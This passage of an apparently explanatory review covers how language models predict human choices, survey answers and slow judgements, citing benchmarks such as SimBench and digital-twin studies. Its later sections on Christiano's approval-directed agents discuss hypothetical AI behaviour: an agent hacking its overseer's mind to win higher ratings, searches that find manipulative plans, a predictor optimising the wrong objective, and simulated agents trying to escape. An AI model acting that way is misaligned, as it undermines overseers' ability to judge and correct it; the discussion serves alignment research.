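Model size mattered much more on eighteen experiments that were not in the training data, where the same eight models had losses from 0.788 to 1.033. Making a fine-tuned model ten times as large reduced its loss by 0.104 nats in one model family and 0.172 in another, compared with 0.014 and 0.026 on familiar experiments. Only three of the fourteen fine-tuned models predicted the new experiments better than the best model without fine-tuning, so training a small model on human choices does not guarantee that it will predict choices in unfamiliar experiments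 well.

### What SimBench measures

Unlike Centaur, which predicts individual choices, *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models predict the answers of groups. It combines 20 datasets of multiple-choice questions, with participants from more than 130 countries. The datasets include opinion surveys from several continents, personality tests, moral dilemmas, choices between gambles and ratings of jokes.

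A model receives a question and a short description of the group, such as American workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing website, and predicts what share of the group chose each answer. In 7,167 test cases the group is everyone in the dataset. In another 6,343 it is narrower, such as people aged 30 to 49. The score is

**100 × (1 − error of the prediction / error of predicting equal shares)**

The error is the share of answers that would have to change for the predicted distribution to match the real one. The benchmark divides this by the error from predicting an equal share for every option. It averages that second error over each dataset, because it would be zero on a question where people split equally. A perfect prediction scores 100, and one no better than equal shares scores 0.

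Suppose 70% of a group chose the first of three answers, 20% the second and 10% the third. A prediction of one third for each answer has an error of 36.7%. A prediction of 50%, 30% and 20% has an error of 20%, so it scores about 45 if the question is typical of its dataset. A modal prediction, which puts 100% on the first answer, has an error of 30% and scores about 18. If the real shares were 40%, 35% and 25%, the modal prediction would have an error of 60% and a score far below zero.

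Hu and colleagues tested 45 models. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. On average, 19% of the answers in Claude's predicted distributions would have to change to match the real ones, compared with 35% if every answer option were given an equal share. Even the best model's predictions were therefore only modestly better than a guess made without knowing anything about the group.

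### The trend with size

The table shows SimBench scores for two families of models. A base model has only learned to continue text, while an instruction-tuned model has had further training to act as an assistant.

| Model family | 7–8 billion parameters | 14 billion | 32 billion | 70–72 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, instruction-tuned | −0.2 | – | – | 16.6 | 28.4 |
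| Qwen2.5, instruction-tuned | 6.4 | 20.8 | 23.8 | 27.6 | – |
| Llama 3.1, base | 4.1 | – | – | 1.2 | – |
| Qwen2.5, base | 8.8 | 11.9 | 12.3 | 13.3 | – |

Hu and colleagues describe the trend as log-linear, meaning each doubling in size adds about the same number of points. A straight line through the three instruction-tuned Llama models gives 5.1 points per doubling. Qwen's instruction-tuned models gain 14.4 points from 7 to 14 billion parameters, but only about 2.9 points per doubling after that. The Llama base model does worse at 70 billion parameters than at 8 billion.

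These differences make long extrapolations unreliable. If the Llama line continued, a model would need about 30 trillion parameters to score 60. If the line through the three larger Qwen models continued, a model would need about 170 trillion. Both estimates assume that the gains don't shrink any further and that nothing changes except size. Neither trend can stay a straight line forever, because no score can exceed 100.

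Larger models do not always score higher on SimBench. Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters scored 18.6, more than the instruction-tuned Llama with 70 billion, and the Gemma 3 with 27 billion did no better than the smaller one. Training clearly matters too. Across eight models, SimBench scores correlated at 0.94 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning, but at only 0.48 with scores on competition mathematics. If this pattern holds, improving a model's general knowledge will tend to make it better at predicting groups, even if its developers don't intend that.

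The models in SimBench date from spring 2025 or earlier. *OdysSim* (2026) tests newer systems, including GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on a range of simulation tasks. Several of the proprietary systems scored between 74 and 78 on one of these tests, SocSci210, which comes from social-science experiments. We can't tell from these scores how much the systems would improve on the 40.8 in SimBench, because SimBench uses different questions and a different score.

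### Assistants and base models

Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where most people gave the same answer, but lowered it where people were very divided. Tuning began to lower the score when the entropy of the real answers reached about 80% of its maximum, which for two possible answers is a split of about 76% to 24%.

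They explain this by how the two kinds of model learn. Training penalizes a base model heavily for giving a low probability to something that people often write, so the model learns to cover many possibilities. Instruction tuning rewards a good response, which encourages a model to concentrate on one answer. Hu and colleagues estimated that tuning directly raised the SimBench score by 6.5 points, probably because the models followed the question better, and lowered it by 1.7 points by making their predictions less varied.

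Binz and colleagues' 2026 paper seems to contradict the finding that instruction tuning helps overall. On Psych-201, instruction-tuned models almost always predicted people's responses worse than their base models did. Newer base models predicted better than older ones, but tuning also worsened predictions more in newer models. In the Qwen family, the loss rose from 0.02 standard deviations in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5. The tuned models' greater certainty can't fully explain the loss, because the answers they rated most likely were also less accurate.

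The two projects obtained their predictions differently, which may explain much of the disagreement. Binz and colleagues measured the probability a model gave to a person's actual response when continuing the transcript. Hu and colleagues did something similar with base models, but asked instruction-tuned models to state the percentage of the group that would choose each answer. When they used the tuned models' answer probabilities instead, the scores were much worse and often far below zero. An instruction-tuned model can therefore imitate a group poorly and still give a useful estimate of its answers. A developer who wants a prediction should probably ask the model for an estimate.

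Fine-tuning on human choices can also improve a base model. Centaur, a Llama base model fine-tuned this way, scored 8.5 on SimBench, compared with 1.2 for the original base model and 16.6 for the instruction-tuned one. The fine-tuning preserved the base model's ability to represent disagreement but gave it only part of the instruction-tuned model's advantage on questions with a clear majority. Minitaur, a smaller version of Centaur with 8 billion parameters, scored higher, at 14.5.

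Reasoning before answering made little difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 40.8 without it and 39.5 when it could write up to 4,000 tokens (pieces of words) of reasoning first. OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 27.8 to 29.0 when it reasoned for longer. Asking GPT-4.1 to think step by step lowered its score from 34.6 to 33.1. Hu and colleagues suggest that explicit reasoning makes the predictions too rational, since people often answer by habit or rule of thumb. Whether reasoning helps may depend on training. Zhu and colleagues, cited by Oh and Gobet, used reinforcement learning to train a model on risky choices and found that its written reasoning contributed to its accuracy.

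### Questions that models predict badly

The models did best on ordinary opinion surveys and worse on choices, such as which gamble to take or whom to save in a moral dilemma. They did worst on joke ratings, a test of Machiavellianism (a willingness to manipulate others) and a survey about conspiracy theories. On these, even the best models often did worse than a guess that equal shares of people would give each answer. Hu and colleagues suspect that training assistants to behave well makes them poor at representing people who behave badly. If so, a model's average score can't support a safety argument that requires predicting malicious users.

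Predictions were less accurate for narrower groups than for the general population. On the same questions, scores were 9.9 points lower for groups defined by how religious they were, 5.0 lower for political groups and 1.2 lower for men or women. Hu and colleagues deliberately chose questions on which groups differ, so the drop is probably smaller on an ordinary survey question.

In *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) found that model size made no difference on some tasks. Larger models were no better at matching people's aversion to risk, or the way people use what they learned in one task to guess the rewards in a related one. The researchers also fine-tuned models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on these tasks, and again the larger ones had no clear advantage. Fine-tuning may still have helped, because it can make models of different sizes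 nearly equal by greatly improving the small ones, as it did for Oh and Gobet's models on familiar experiments.

### What a scaling law assumes

Ziems and colleagues also measured the effect of computation more cleanly than SimBench could. They tested 85 models with the same architecture and the same training text, varying only how much computation went into training them, from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations. The tests were survey answers from the World Values Survey, choices from Psych-101, and a long-running American study in which the model had to predict people's answers in 2019 from their answers in earlier decades. They fitted the line

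**log(loss) = α + β × log(computation)**

where β is negative if more computation helps. The line explained 97% of the variation in loss for Psych-101, 88% for the American study and 85% for the World Values Survey.

To estimate how much lower loss would improve accuracy, the researchers compared the two in 35 other models with up to 70 billion parameters. They expect accuracy on most opinion and behaviour tasks to improve considerably with 10 to 100 times as much computation. They expect slower improvement in predictions about people's later lives and about populations that write little of the English text on the web.

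The extrapolation assumes that the line stays straight at larger scales and that the relation between loss and accuracy stays the same. Ziems and colleagues point to a case in which a similar line predicted a model's loss to within 0.2%, even though the model was 300 times beyond the fitted range. But that line described general training loss. The line for predicting people also has no lower limit, so it implies that enough computation would bring the loss close to zero, which is impossible if people's answers are partly unpredictable from the information given.

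The floor is easy to miss. Suppose the lowest possible loss is 0.40 nats, a model's current loss is 0.70, and each tenfold increase in computation removes a fifth of the difference. The first increase brings the loss to 0.64. A straight line fitted to these two points on logarithmic axes predicts 0.585 after the next increase, close to the true value of 0.592. After ten increases, the line predicts 0.29, well below the floor, while the true loss is 0.43. A good fit over a factor of 100 in computation therefore gives little information about the ceiling on accuracy.

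### Ceiling or modelling error

Most of the remaining error on SimBench probably comes from the models, because chance differences between individuals largely cancel out in a big group. If 300 people choose among four equally popular answers, random variation in who took part would typically change about 4% of the answers, compared with the best model's error of 19%. Most of the survey datasets have at least 300 people in each group, although a few of the other datasets have far fewer. Models also differ widely on the same questions, which shows that many of them use their information poorly. To remove the error, developers may need more data about neglected populations as well as larger models.

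When fine-tuned models predict unfamiliar experiments, some of the error is also clearly modelling error. Larger models do better with the same transcripts, and Oh and Gobet saw no sign of a ceiling. Low accuracy on a new kind of decision is therefore weak evidence that the decision is unpredictable.

For new people in familiar experiments, the evidence suggests a limit on how well models can predict choices but doesn't establish one. Models of very different sizes have nearly the same loss, and more data helps less and less. For the 14-billion-parameter model, successive doublings of the data reduced the loss by 0.016, 0.013, 0.009 and 0.008 nats. If the gains kept shrinking at about that rate, all future doublings together would reduce it by about 0.03 more, which would raise the typical probability the model gives to the actual choice from 60% to 62%. But all these models learned from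 the same data in the same way, so they could all be missing the same patterns. Oh and Gobet acknowledge that the limit may come from the training method.

More information about the participants might lower the loss further, as their earlier choices did for Centaur. But when Binz and colleagues (2026) added facts such as a participant's age, education and questionnaire results to the transcript, the predictions hardly changed. Either those facts are little help in predicting how someone will behave in a laboratory task, or the models had not learned to use them.

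## Simulations of particular people from interviews and surveys

Adding a participant's age, education and questionnaire results hardly improved Binz and colleagues' predictions of laboratory choices. Those choices may be an unusually hard test of whether personal information helps, since a person's background has very little bearing on which slot machine they try next. Personal information is more likely to help predict opinions. Several research teams have therefore given a language model a long interview with a person, or hundreds of their survey answers, and measured how much this improves its predictions of their other answers.

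### What a two-hour interview adds

Park and colleagues used an AI interviewer, which followed a script of 99 questions on subjects such as childhood, work, health, money and politics, and added about 82 follow-up questions when answers seemed incomplete. Sociologists outside the team had written the script for another project, so the researchers could not tailor it to their tests. Participants then answered the General Social Survey and a personality questionnaire, and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

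The simulations need no training. The researchers put the whole transcript, which includes about 6,500 words spoken by the participant, into the model's prompt and ask the model to answer up to four questions as that person would. Giving the model more time to reason did not change its accuracy.

The first version of the study, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), used OpenAI's GPT-4o. The simulations matched 68.9% of participants' answers to 177 survey questions, and participants repeated 81.3% of their own answers when asked again, which gives a normalised accuracy of 0.85. But the interview had asked some of the survey's questions in almost the same words, such as whether the participant's mother worked while they were growing up. The revised version drops 27 of these questions, and GPT-4o's normalised accuracy on the remaining 150 is 0.83. It also repeats the test with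 a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

| What the model receives | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, race and politics | 56.2% | 60.4% |
| A paragraph of self-description | 56.2% | 59.7% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 64.9% | 69.3% |
| The interview | 65.6% | 69.4% |
| The interview and the survey answers | 68.3% | 72.8% |

On the same questions, random guessing would be right 35.2% of the time, and participants repeated 79.5% of their answers.

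With either model, a two-hour interview improves accuracy on these questions by about 9 percentage points over demographics. Replacing GPT-4o with Claude Opus 5.5, which is two years newer, improves it by about 4 points whatever information the model receives. Claude Opus 5.5 with only demographics is still 5 points less accurate than GPT-4o with an interview.

The paragraph of self-description was no more useful than demographics. Participants wrote it as if introducing themselves to a stranger, so it probably repeated much of the demographic information.

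When the researchers randomly removed 80% of each interview transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%, preserving about three-quarters of the gain over demographics. A 24-minute interview might do worse, because random deletion leaves fragments from the whole two hours. Replacing the transcript with a bullet-point summary lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point, so the model was relying mainly on facts and opinions rather than on how people talk.

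Park and colleagues also had a model check which survey answers the interview transcripts stated or implied. On average, a transcript stated the answer to 10.5% of the questions and implied it for another 31%. For example, one participant had been on disability benefits for about 17 years, so they are very unlikely to have a supervisor at work. Transcripts stated or implied 70% of the answers about facts and behaviour, but only about a quarter of those about political, social and moral attitudes. The interview improved accuracy by 5 points even on questions where the transcript neither stated nor implied the answer.

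Other researchers would struggle to repeat this work because the team has not released the interviews, which contain private details. Three of the researchers co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people, after they had designed the study and collected the data.

### Personality scores and economic games

Richer information also improved predictions of personality. The questionnaire scores five traits from 1 to 5, and predicting the average score for everybody gives a typical error of 0.65 points. Simulations given only demographics had the same error. The error fell to 0.57 with the interview, 0.49 with survey answers and 0.47 with both. Participants' own scores typically changed by 0.30 points over two weeks.

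In the economic games, however, the model's predictions were about as accurate as predicting the average choice for everyone. In one game, a player decides how much money to give to somebody else. In another, players choose how much to contribute to a shared fund. On a scale from 0 to 1, predicting the average choice gives an error of 0.28. The model's error was 0.27 with demographics, 0.28 with the interview and 0.29 with both the interview and survey answers. Participants' own choices changed by 0.21 on average when they played again, so the choices weren't simply random. Park and colleagues attribute the failure partly to the model's tendency to predict that people will maximise their earnings.

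The interviews also contained little relevant evidence. People can describe their values at length without revealing what they will do when generosity costs them money. No participant said how they would play, and the checking model found a basis for inferring it in only 5.5% of cases.

The model mentioned in the first section, which got the lowest error by giving nearly everyone the same answer, had an error of 0.24. It could do better than predicting the average for everyone because the average is not the best single guess when the score is the absolute error. Suppose seven players out of ten give away half their money and three give nothing. Predicting the average, 35%, for everyone gives a mean error of 21 percentage points. Predicting 50% for everyone gives a mean error of only 15 points, without any information about who will be generous. A low error in these games is therefore weak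 evidence that a predictor can tell people apart.

### Digital twins from 500 answers

In this research, a digital twin is a language model's simulation of one real person, based on that person's data. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) introduced a public dataset for building digital twins. Over four sessions totalling about two and a half hours, 2,058 Americans answered 500 questions, including 279 about personality and 85 that tested cognitive abilities. The last session repeated 88 questions, most of them from well-known experiments on biases in judgement.

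The researchers put each person's other answers into the prompt of GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, and had it predict those 88. For a question with a numerical scale, they scored each prediction as

**accuracy = 1 − |prediction − answer| / range of the scale**

Predicting 6 when the participant answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 counts as 83% accurate. The twins averaged 71.7%, compared with 81.7% for participants' own repeated answers. The ratio of these scores gives a normalised accuracy of 0.88, but random guessing already scored 59.2%, so the twins covered 56% of the distance between random guessing and the participants' own consistency. Changing the model or the prompt format, or training the model further on data from 500 of the participants, left accuracy between 68% and 72%.

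Some of the errors were large and systematic. Toubia and colleagues asked whether people would accept a vaccine with a 5% risk of death to prevent a flu that kills 10% of those who catch it. About 45% of participants refused, but only 4% of the twins did, so the simulations missed at least nine refusals in ten. Predicting the most common answer could explain this, since a slight majority accepted and the model may have had no way to identify the others. It can't explain the result on another question, where all the twins chose the best strategy but only about 30% of participants did. When asked to estimate the number of African countries in the United Nations, 98.8% of the twins gave the correct answer, 54. The prompts included each person's results on tests of knowledge and reasoning, so a better predictor could have predicted more mistakes.

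### Telling people apart

Comparing the twins with random guessing doesn't show whether the 500 answers helped. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested this by varying what they told the model about each person. They invited the same participants back for 19 new studies and compared them with their twins on 164 measures, such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job.

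| What the model receives | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| No model (random answers) | 62.9% | 0.00 |
| The question alone | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| The full set of answers | 74.8% | 0.20 |

Most of the improvement over random answers came from reading the question. The full set of answers was no more accurate than 14 demographic facts, since the difference of 0.2 points could easily be due to chance. The main comparison doesn't include a guess of the population's most common answer, but the model that read only the question is a similar baseline, because it had no information about individuals. (Its correlation is above zero because some participants saw different versions of a question.)

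Unlike accuracy, correlation measures whether the people with higher predictions for a question tended to give higher answers. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model given only their demographics might predict 3 for both. Given their full answers, it might predict 3 and 5. Every prediction is wrong by one point, so the accuracy is 83% in both cases, but only the second pair of predictions puts the two people in the right order.

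Predictions can therefore have high accuracy but low correlation when most people answer within a narrow part of the scale, because a prediction near the middle of that part is close for most people. On one measure of lack of control, predictions from demographics had an accuracy of 89.2% and a correlation of 0.11. Using the full answers raised the correlation to 0.56 but the accuracy only to 90.7%.

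Which score matters depends on what the prediction is for. Someone choosing which users to consult about a plan needs to know who is most likely to object, even if the predicted strength of every objection is wrong. Predictions that correlate with people's answers can also be corrected to make them more accurate. In the example, a developer who saw a few real answers could subtract one point from each of the second pair of predictions and get both exactly right, but no such correction would help the first pair. With an average correlation of 0.20, however, even a perfect correction would leave the typical error only 2% smaller than predicting the average for everyone, because the predictions would account for only 4% of the variance in people's answers.

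Park and colleagues report much higher correlations for personality, such as 0.83 with the interview, but these aren't comparable because they are calculated across the five traits within each person, then averaged over people. Most people rate themselves as more agreeable than neurotic. In Twin-2K-500 the averages are 4.00 and 2.71, so predicting the average profile for everyone would produce a positive correlation for most participants. Predictions based on demographics instead of the interview still reached 0.73 on this measure.

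The twins' errors were also systematic. Peng and colleagues found that twins gave answers more favorable to hiring by algorithm than the people they represented did, and rated targeted advertising as less intrusive. A pseudo-genie that relied on such twins would overestimate how willing its user was to leave decisions to software.

### Why the results differ

Park and colleagues found a large benefit from personal information, while Peng and colleagues found almost none. Scoring explains part of the difference, because Park and colleagues counted only exact matches. But the simulations also behaved differently. Peng and colleagues' twins gave answers closer to those the model gave without any personal information than to those of the people they represented. Park and colleagues' simulations did the same when given only demographics, matching the model without personal information on 75% of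 answers and the real person on 61%. When given interviews and surveys, they matched that model on 64% of answers and the real person on 73%.

Model capability doesn't seem to be the main reason. Peng and colleagues tried several other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but their best average correlation was 0.23, from GPT-4.1 with less randomness in its answers. GPT-4o, an older model, gained as much from Park and colleagues' interviews as Claude Opus 5.5 did.

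A more likely explanation is how relevant the information was to the questions. Park and colleagues predicted social and political opinions from conversations and surveys on similar subjects. Peng and colleagues often asked about something new, such as a particular algorithm or an unfamiliar product, and most of their information came from personality tests. In the 2024 version of Park and colleagues' study, GPT-4o's normalised accuracy was 0.76 when every survey answer in the same category as the target question was excluded, not far above the 0.71 for demographics. In the revision, which excludes only the questions the model is answering, it was 0.82. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different questions and different numbers of people, but it suggests that much of the benefit of survey answers comes from closely related questions.

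Relevance also helps explain why returns diminish, since a second answer on the same subject often repeats the first. Together, the interview and survey answers improved accuracy by 12 points over demographics, less than the 18-point sum of their separate gains. When Peng and colleagues replaced each person's answers with a summary a tenth as long, they got very similar results. An extra hour of questions probably helps most when it covers a subject the predictor has no information about.

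Past behaviour is probably the most relevant information for predicting behaviour. Centaur predicted choices between gambles much better when it could read a participant's earlier choices, and in the economic games, people's first choices predicted their second choices better than any simulation predicted their first. Park and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a model can accurately predict people's later behaviour from a record of their everyday computer use. Such records could also be cheaper than interviews. The team paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and games. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) addresses the cost differently, by building twins from existing socio-economic surveys, which cover subjects such as employment, family and how people use their time.

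### Predictions over weeks and years

Personal information goes out of date. The results above compare each simulation with the participant's survey answers from the first round. When Park and colleagues used the answers from two weeks later instead, accuracy fell from 72.8% to 70.7% for simulations with interviews and surveys, but only from 60.4% to 60.3% for those with demographics. It fell by 1.6 points with survey answers alone and 0.9 with interviews alone. Some of the benefit of the survey answers was therefore specific to the day they were given. They may have reflected the participant's mood, for example.

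The Fragile Families Challenge, the contest described in the first section, tested predictions over years. *Introduction to the Special Collection on the Fragile Families Challenge*, by Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, describes its purpose as measuring and understanding how predictable lives are. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020) reports that 160 teams predicted six outcomes, and that the best predictions were only slightly better than those of a simple benchmark model. The size of the error depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the method. This result and the later interviews with Charles and other families suggest that missing information was a serious obstacle.

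Distant outcomes are not always harder to predict than survey answers. The winning R² of 0.19 for school grades implies a correlation of at least 0.44 across children, more than twice the average for Peng and colleagues' twins. An average of several grades is probably less erratic than a single answer about an unfamiliar subject. The teams in the contest could also learn from other children's grades, whereas the twins had no examples of how other people had answered the new questions. Developers might therefore improve a twin considerably by training it on other people's answers to the questions they want it to answer.

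Ziems and colleagues expect predictions of life outcomes to improve more slowly than predictions of opinions as language models get larger. Many of the relevant events, like Charles's move to the basement, haven't happened yet when the predictor makes its forecast. A short conversation with him at the time of the move might have revealed it. A pseudo-genie that runs for years would similarly benefit from continuing to talk to its user, however detailed its first interview was.

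## Predicting what a person would conclude after long thought

An AI system can keep its predictions of a user's opinions up to date by talking with her regularly, but some questions would take her days of work to answer. A safety proposal may need the answer she would reach after checking a plan's details and consulting experts, because her first reaction could be badly wrong. In *Predicting Slow Judgment*, Owain Evans, an AI researcher then at the University of Oxford, calls this kind of answer a slow judgement. Examples of slow judgements take a long time to collect. If evaluating a plan takes two weeks, one person would need about 38 years to evaluate a thousand plans.

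Predicting slow judgements can also depend less on the predictor's access to information and more on its capability. Suppose a careful accountant adds up ten thousand receipts, and a predictor has copies of them all. Her total will almost certainly be correct, so the copies are all the information the predictor needs, but it still has to do the addition. The ceiling on its accuracy is close to perfect, and nearly all its error is modelling error. Predicting considered judgements is partly like this. Long thought may also even out the effects of moods, which make quick answers erratic.

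### Choosing the action with the highest predicted rating

Christiano's *Approval directed agents*, an essay on Arbital first published in 2014, proposes an agent called Arthur that relies on predicted judgements instead of pursuing a goal. Arthur estimates how its human overseer, Hugh, would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Like the pseudo-genie, Arthur mostly acts on predictions of what a person would say.

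Prediction is easiest to specify if Arthur contains a system that can assign probabilities to ordinary sentences. For each action, Arthur uses this system to predict how Hugh would rate the action from 0 to 1 if he understood the situation and had a few hours to think. Christiano was less comfortable with an Arthur that learned only from examples of Hugh's ratings, and wouldn't have used one when the stakes were high. He later came to think that researchers could aim for systems trained in roughly this way.

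Most of the ratings are hypothetical, so the imagined Hugh might have assistants, powerful computers or the benefit of hindsight, and could spend hours on each of the billions of small decisions Arthur makes every second. But the more help he has, the harder it is to check the prediction against anything the real Hugh does.

Arthur acts only on decisions that look good to both itself and Hugh, so the less able of the two limits how good the decisions can be. In chess, Arthur would play the moves Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the best ones.

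Christiano also worried that very long thought might change what Hugh cares about, or convince Hugh that he is living in a simulation. Christiano considered this a severe problem for the virtual person in his 2012 proposal. He thought a few hours at a desk under normal conditions would be much safer and much easier to predict.

### Why errors might be mild

Christiano expected approval-directed agents to "fail gracefully". If Hugh, the overseer, rated actions superficially out of apathy, Arthur, the agent, would do its work half-heartedly and somebody would soon notice, unless Hugh deliberately approved actions that hid the problem. An agent with the wrong goal, by contrast, has a reason to hide its mistakes. Christiano thought errors in Arthur's predictions would often be mild too. Even a fairly weak reasoner could learn that Hugh tends to disapprove of actions that take control away from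 him, and Hugh can rate "consult Hugh" highly.

This is plausible for ratings that are only careless, but when the stakes are high, even a small error in a predicted rating can matter. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur crosses.

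Hugh could prevent this by giving an unnecessary detour a rating, d, that is only slightly below 1. If he rates a safe crossing and a necessary detour at 1, and a fatal crossing at 0, Arthur takes the detour when

**0.01 + 0.99 × d > 0.99**

This requires d to be above about 0.99. If Hugh's real rating would be 0.995 and Arthur predicts 0.975, Arthur drives across. Christiano also suggested that Hugh give crossing a high rating only if Arthur knows that the bridge is safe. Arthur could then predict a low rating without knowing the bridge's condition, although Hugh would have to understand what Arthur believes and why.

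### Searching for high ratings

A more serious objection is that a search for the highest predicted rating also finds the predictor's mistakes. Suppose the predictor mistakenly gives one action in a million an absurdly high rating. If Arthur considers three actions, the chance that they include such a mistake is three in a million. If it considers ten million, the chance is over 99.99%, and Arthur will probably choose one of the mistakes. The predictor's average accuracy is the same in both cases. Researchers have measured this kind of effect in reward models, which predict which AI outputs people prefer. A short list isn't necessarily safe either, because the process that proposes the three actions might favour actions that the predictor overrates.

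Perfect prediction wouldn't solve the whole problem. In an online discussion of the essay, one commenter imagined a machine with unlimited computing power and a scan of Hugh that is accurate to the atom. For each option, a new virtual Hugh reads a detailed description and turns a dial to show how much he approves. The commenter argued that the search would find a sequence of actions whose description brainwashes Hugh into approving. The simulation would predict his response exactly, but his approval would be a mistake, much as in Yudkowsky's example of a user who approves a fatal proposal.

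A commenter replied that this happens only if Hugh rates whole sequences. If he rates individual actions, the search can only look for one that he approves of, which presumably leaves less room for a manipulative message. The commenter also pointed out that the description harms the virtual Hugh who reads it, and that carrying out the actions might do no damage. This is not very reassuring, because a plan chosen for manipulating its reader could do almost anything when Arthur carries it out. Ideally, Hugh would be smarter than whatever generates the options, but the commenter conceded that a long enough search would still find actions he misjudges.

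Arthur might also interfere with the real Hugh. Christiano discussed a case in which it can either do nothing or hack Hugh's mind:

| Who gives the rating | Doing nothing | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Hugh | 0.9 | 0 |
| Hugh after a hack | 0 | 1 |

The numbers are only for illustration. An agent that maximises the rating it will actually receive compares 0.9 with 1 and hacks Hugh. Arthur instead compares how the same Hugh would rate both actions, but it may not know whether that Hugh will have been hacked. If it expects to hack him with probability h, doing nothing has an expected rating of 0.9 × (1 − h) and hacking has an expected rating of h. Hacking has the higher expected rating if h is above about 47%, so Arthur's belief that it will hack Hugh could be self-fulfilling. Christiano's solution was to ask how Hugh would rate each action if Arthur didn't take it, so that the ratings come from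 a Hugh whom that action hasn't affected.

Christiano's broader answer to the problem of searching was that Hugh's approval should also guide Arthur's internal reasoning. Hugh would presumably disapprove of a computation that looks for ways to exploit his errors, so Arthur wouldn't run it. A critic objected that Hugh would then just make his mistakes when judging the reasoning. The objection seems strong, because people are often worse at judging the steps of a computation than its result. Christiano thought the most important question for further research was probably whether an intelligent agent could work this way without pursuing goals internally.

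### Raising the overseer's ability

If the ability of Hugh, the human overseer, limits that of Arthur, the AI agent, Arthur can help by advising Hugh. In Arbital's *Approval-directed bootstrapping*, Christiano suggests that an agent that thinks for a long time can oversee a slightly smarter agent, which can then oversee an even smarter one.

He defines an action's rating as the one Hugh would give if asked to rate the action instead of letting Arthur take it. Hugh can consult Arthur before answering. Hugh also oversees the Arthur that advises him, and can consult Arthur again while doing so. Developers can avoid running this endless chain by asking the real Hugh to rate a random sample of proposed actions and training Arthur to predict his answers. As Arthur improves, its advice does too, which makes Hugh a more capable overseer when he gives new ratings.

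Bootstrapping makes prediction harder because the judgements that Arthur has to predict keep changing. Ratings that Hugh gave with help from a weaker assistant are evidence about a less able overseer than the one Arthur now has to predict. Also, if Arthur's bad advice persuades Hugh to approve a harmful action, that rating can enter the training data, and the next version of Arthur learns that Hugh approves of such actions. Christiano expected the process to work as long as early overseers approve of moving to more powerful ones and can recognise real improvements. But an overseer who relies on an assistant to recognise improvements may not notice when its advice gets worse.

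*Predicting Slow Judgments*, a project page from the research organisation Ought, describes a related two-step method. Amplification gives a person more help with a judgement, and distillation trains a fast system to predict the result. At first, when the person has little help, distillation is much like predicting slow judgements.

### Must the predictor be able to plan?

Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, wrote up a conversation with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about goal-directed and act-based systems. Goal-directed systems pursue an outcome, while act-based systems, such as approval-directed agents, rely on short-term predictions about people. Taylor saw an advantage in act-based systems because developers can test short-term predictions against what people do. Soares agreed, but pointed out that a system able to predict people who reason towards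 goals probably contains similar reasoning.

In the discussion that followed, Taylor gave the strongest version of this argument she could, though it didn't fully convince her. In her version, a system predicts what a researcher will conclude after two weeks of work. Simulating the researcher physically would take far too much computation, so the system has to find a shorter route to the conclusion, which means deciding which thoughts are worth pursuing. If the problem has several parts, for example, the system may have to divide it up and solve each part. If it chooses unhelpful parts, it will waste computation and predict badly. Taylor concluded that a system that predicts the researcher well must plan its thinking at least as competently as the researcher does, though its steps might look nothing like the researcher's.

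She thought this was much less clear for a judgement that takes one minute, because recognising shallow patterns might be enough. That would fit the survey results, which hardly changed when models reasoned before answering. But people usually answer survey questions quickly, so we can learn little from those results about two weeks of research.

Another participant replied that a model far simpler than his whole brain could approximately predict most of what he does. He also argued that a system can learn to predict planners without a built-in ability to plan, just as it can learn to predict the weather without a built-in weather module. Taylor agreed that a network could learn to plan without anybody understanding how. Developers may therefore not need to understand planning to build the predictor. But the predictor may still need to plan, and planning that nobody understands is arguably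 more dangerous.

How much planning the system needs also depends on what it has to predict. A colleague might confidently predict, without repeating any of the researcher's work, that she will reject a proposal. But to predict the detailed design of a machine she will invent, the colleague would have to invent the machine. Approval-directed agents only need to predict a rating, which is often easier. But if the rating depends on a subtle flaw that takes two weeks to find, the predictor may have to find the flaw too.

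If Taylor's argument is right, a sufficiently good predictor of long thought carries the same risks as any other capable agent. Christiano mostly agreed, and thought a proposal that "just" requires a predictor may therefore be no easier than building a general AI safely. He disagreed that researchers should respond by first developing a better theory of rational decisions. He expected that an agent that defers to humans could correct its early mistakes about how to reason.

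Taylor described a predictor that could be dangerous because it is excellent at planning but mediocre at working out what people are planning for. It could predict people's plans well during training, then occasionally produce a plan optimised for the wrong objective. A weaker predictor would also make mistakes, but its plans would probably not work. Taylor thought a very accurate predictor would be safe but a partially accurate one might not be, so improving a predictor could make it more dangerous before it becomes safe. Even a perfectly accurate prediction of a researcher's plan could be harmful if the plan was bad. Soares worried that agents simulated inside a predictor might try to escape.

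Testing wouldn't easily reveal such a failure. Developers can check thousands of predictions a day about what a person would conclude after a minute of thought, but checking one prediction about two weeks of research takes two weeks.

### An experiment on slow judgements

Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, tried to make up for the shortage of slow judgements by also collecting quick ones. A person's first impression of a question takes little time to record and often resembles their eventual answer.

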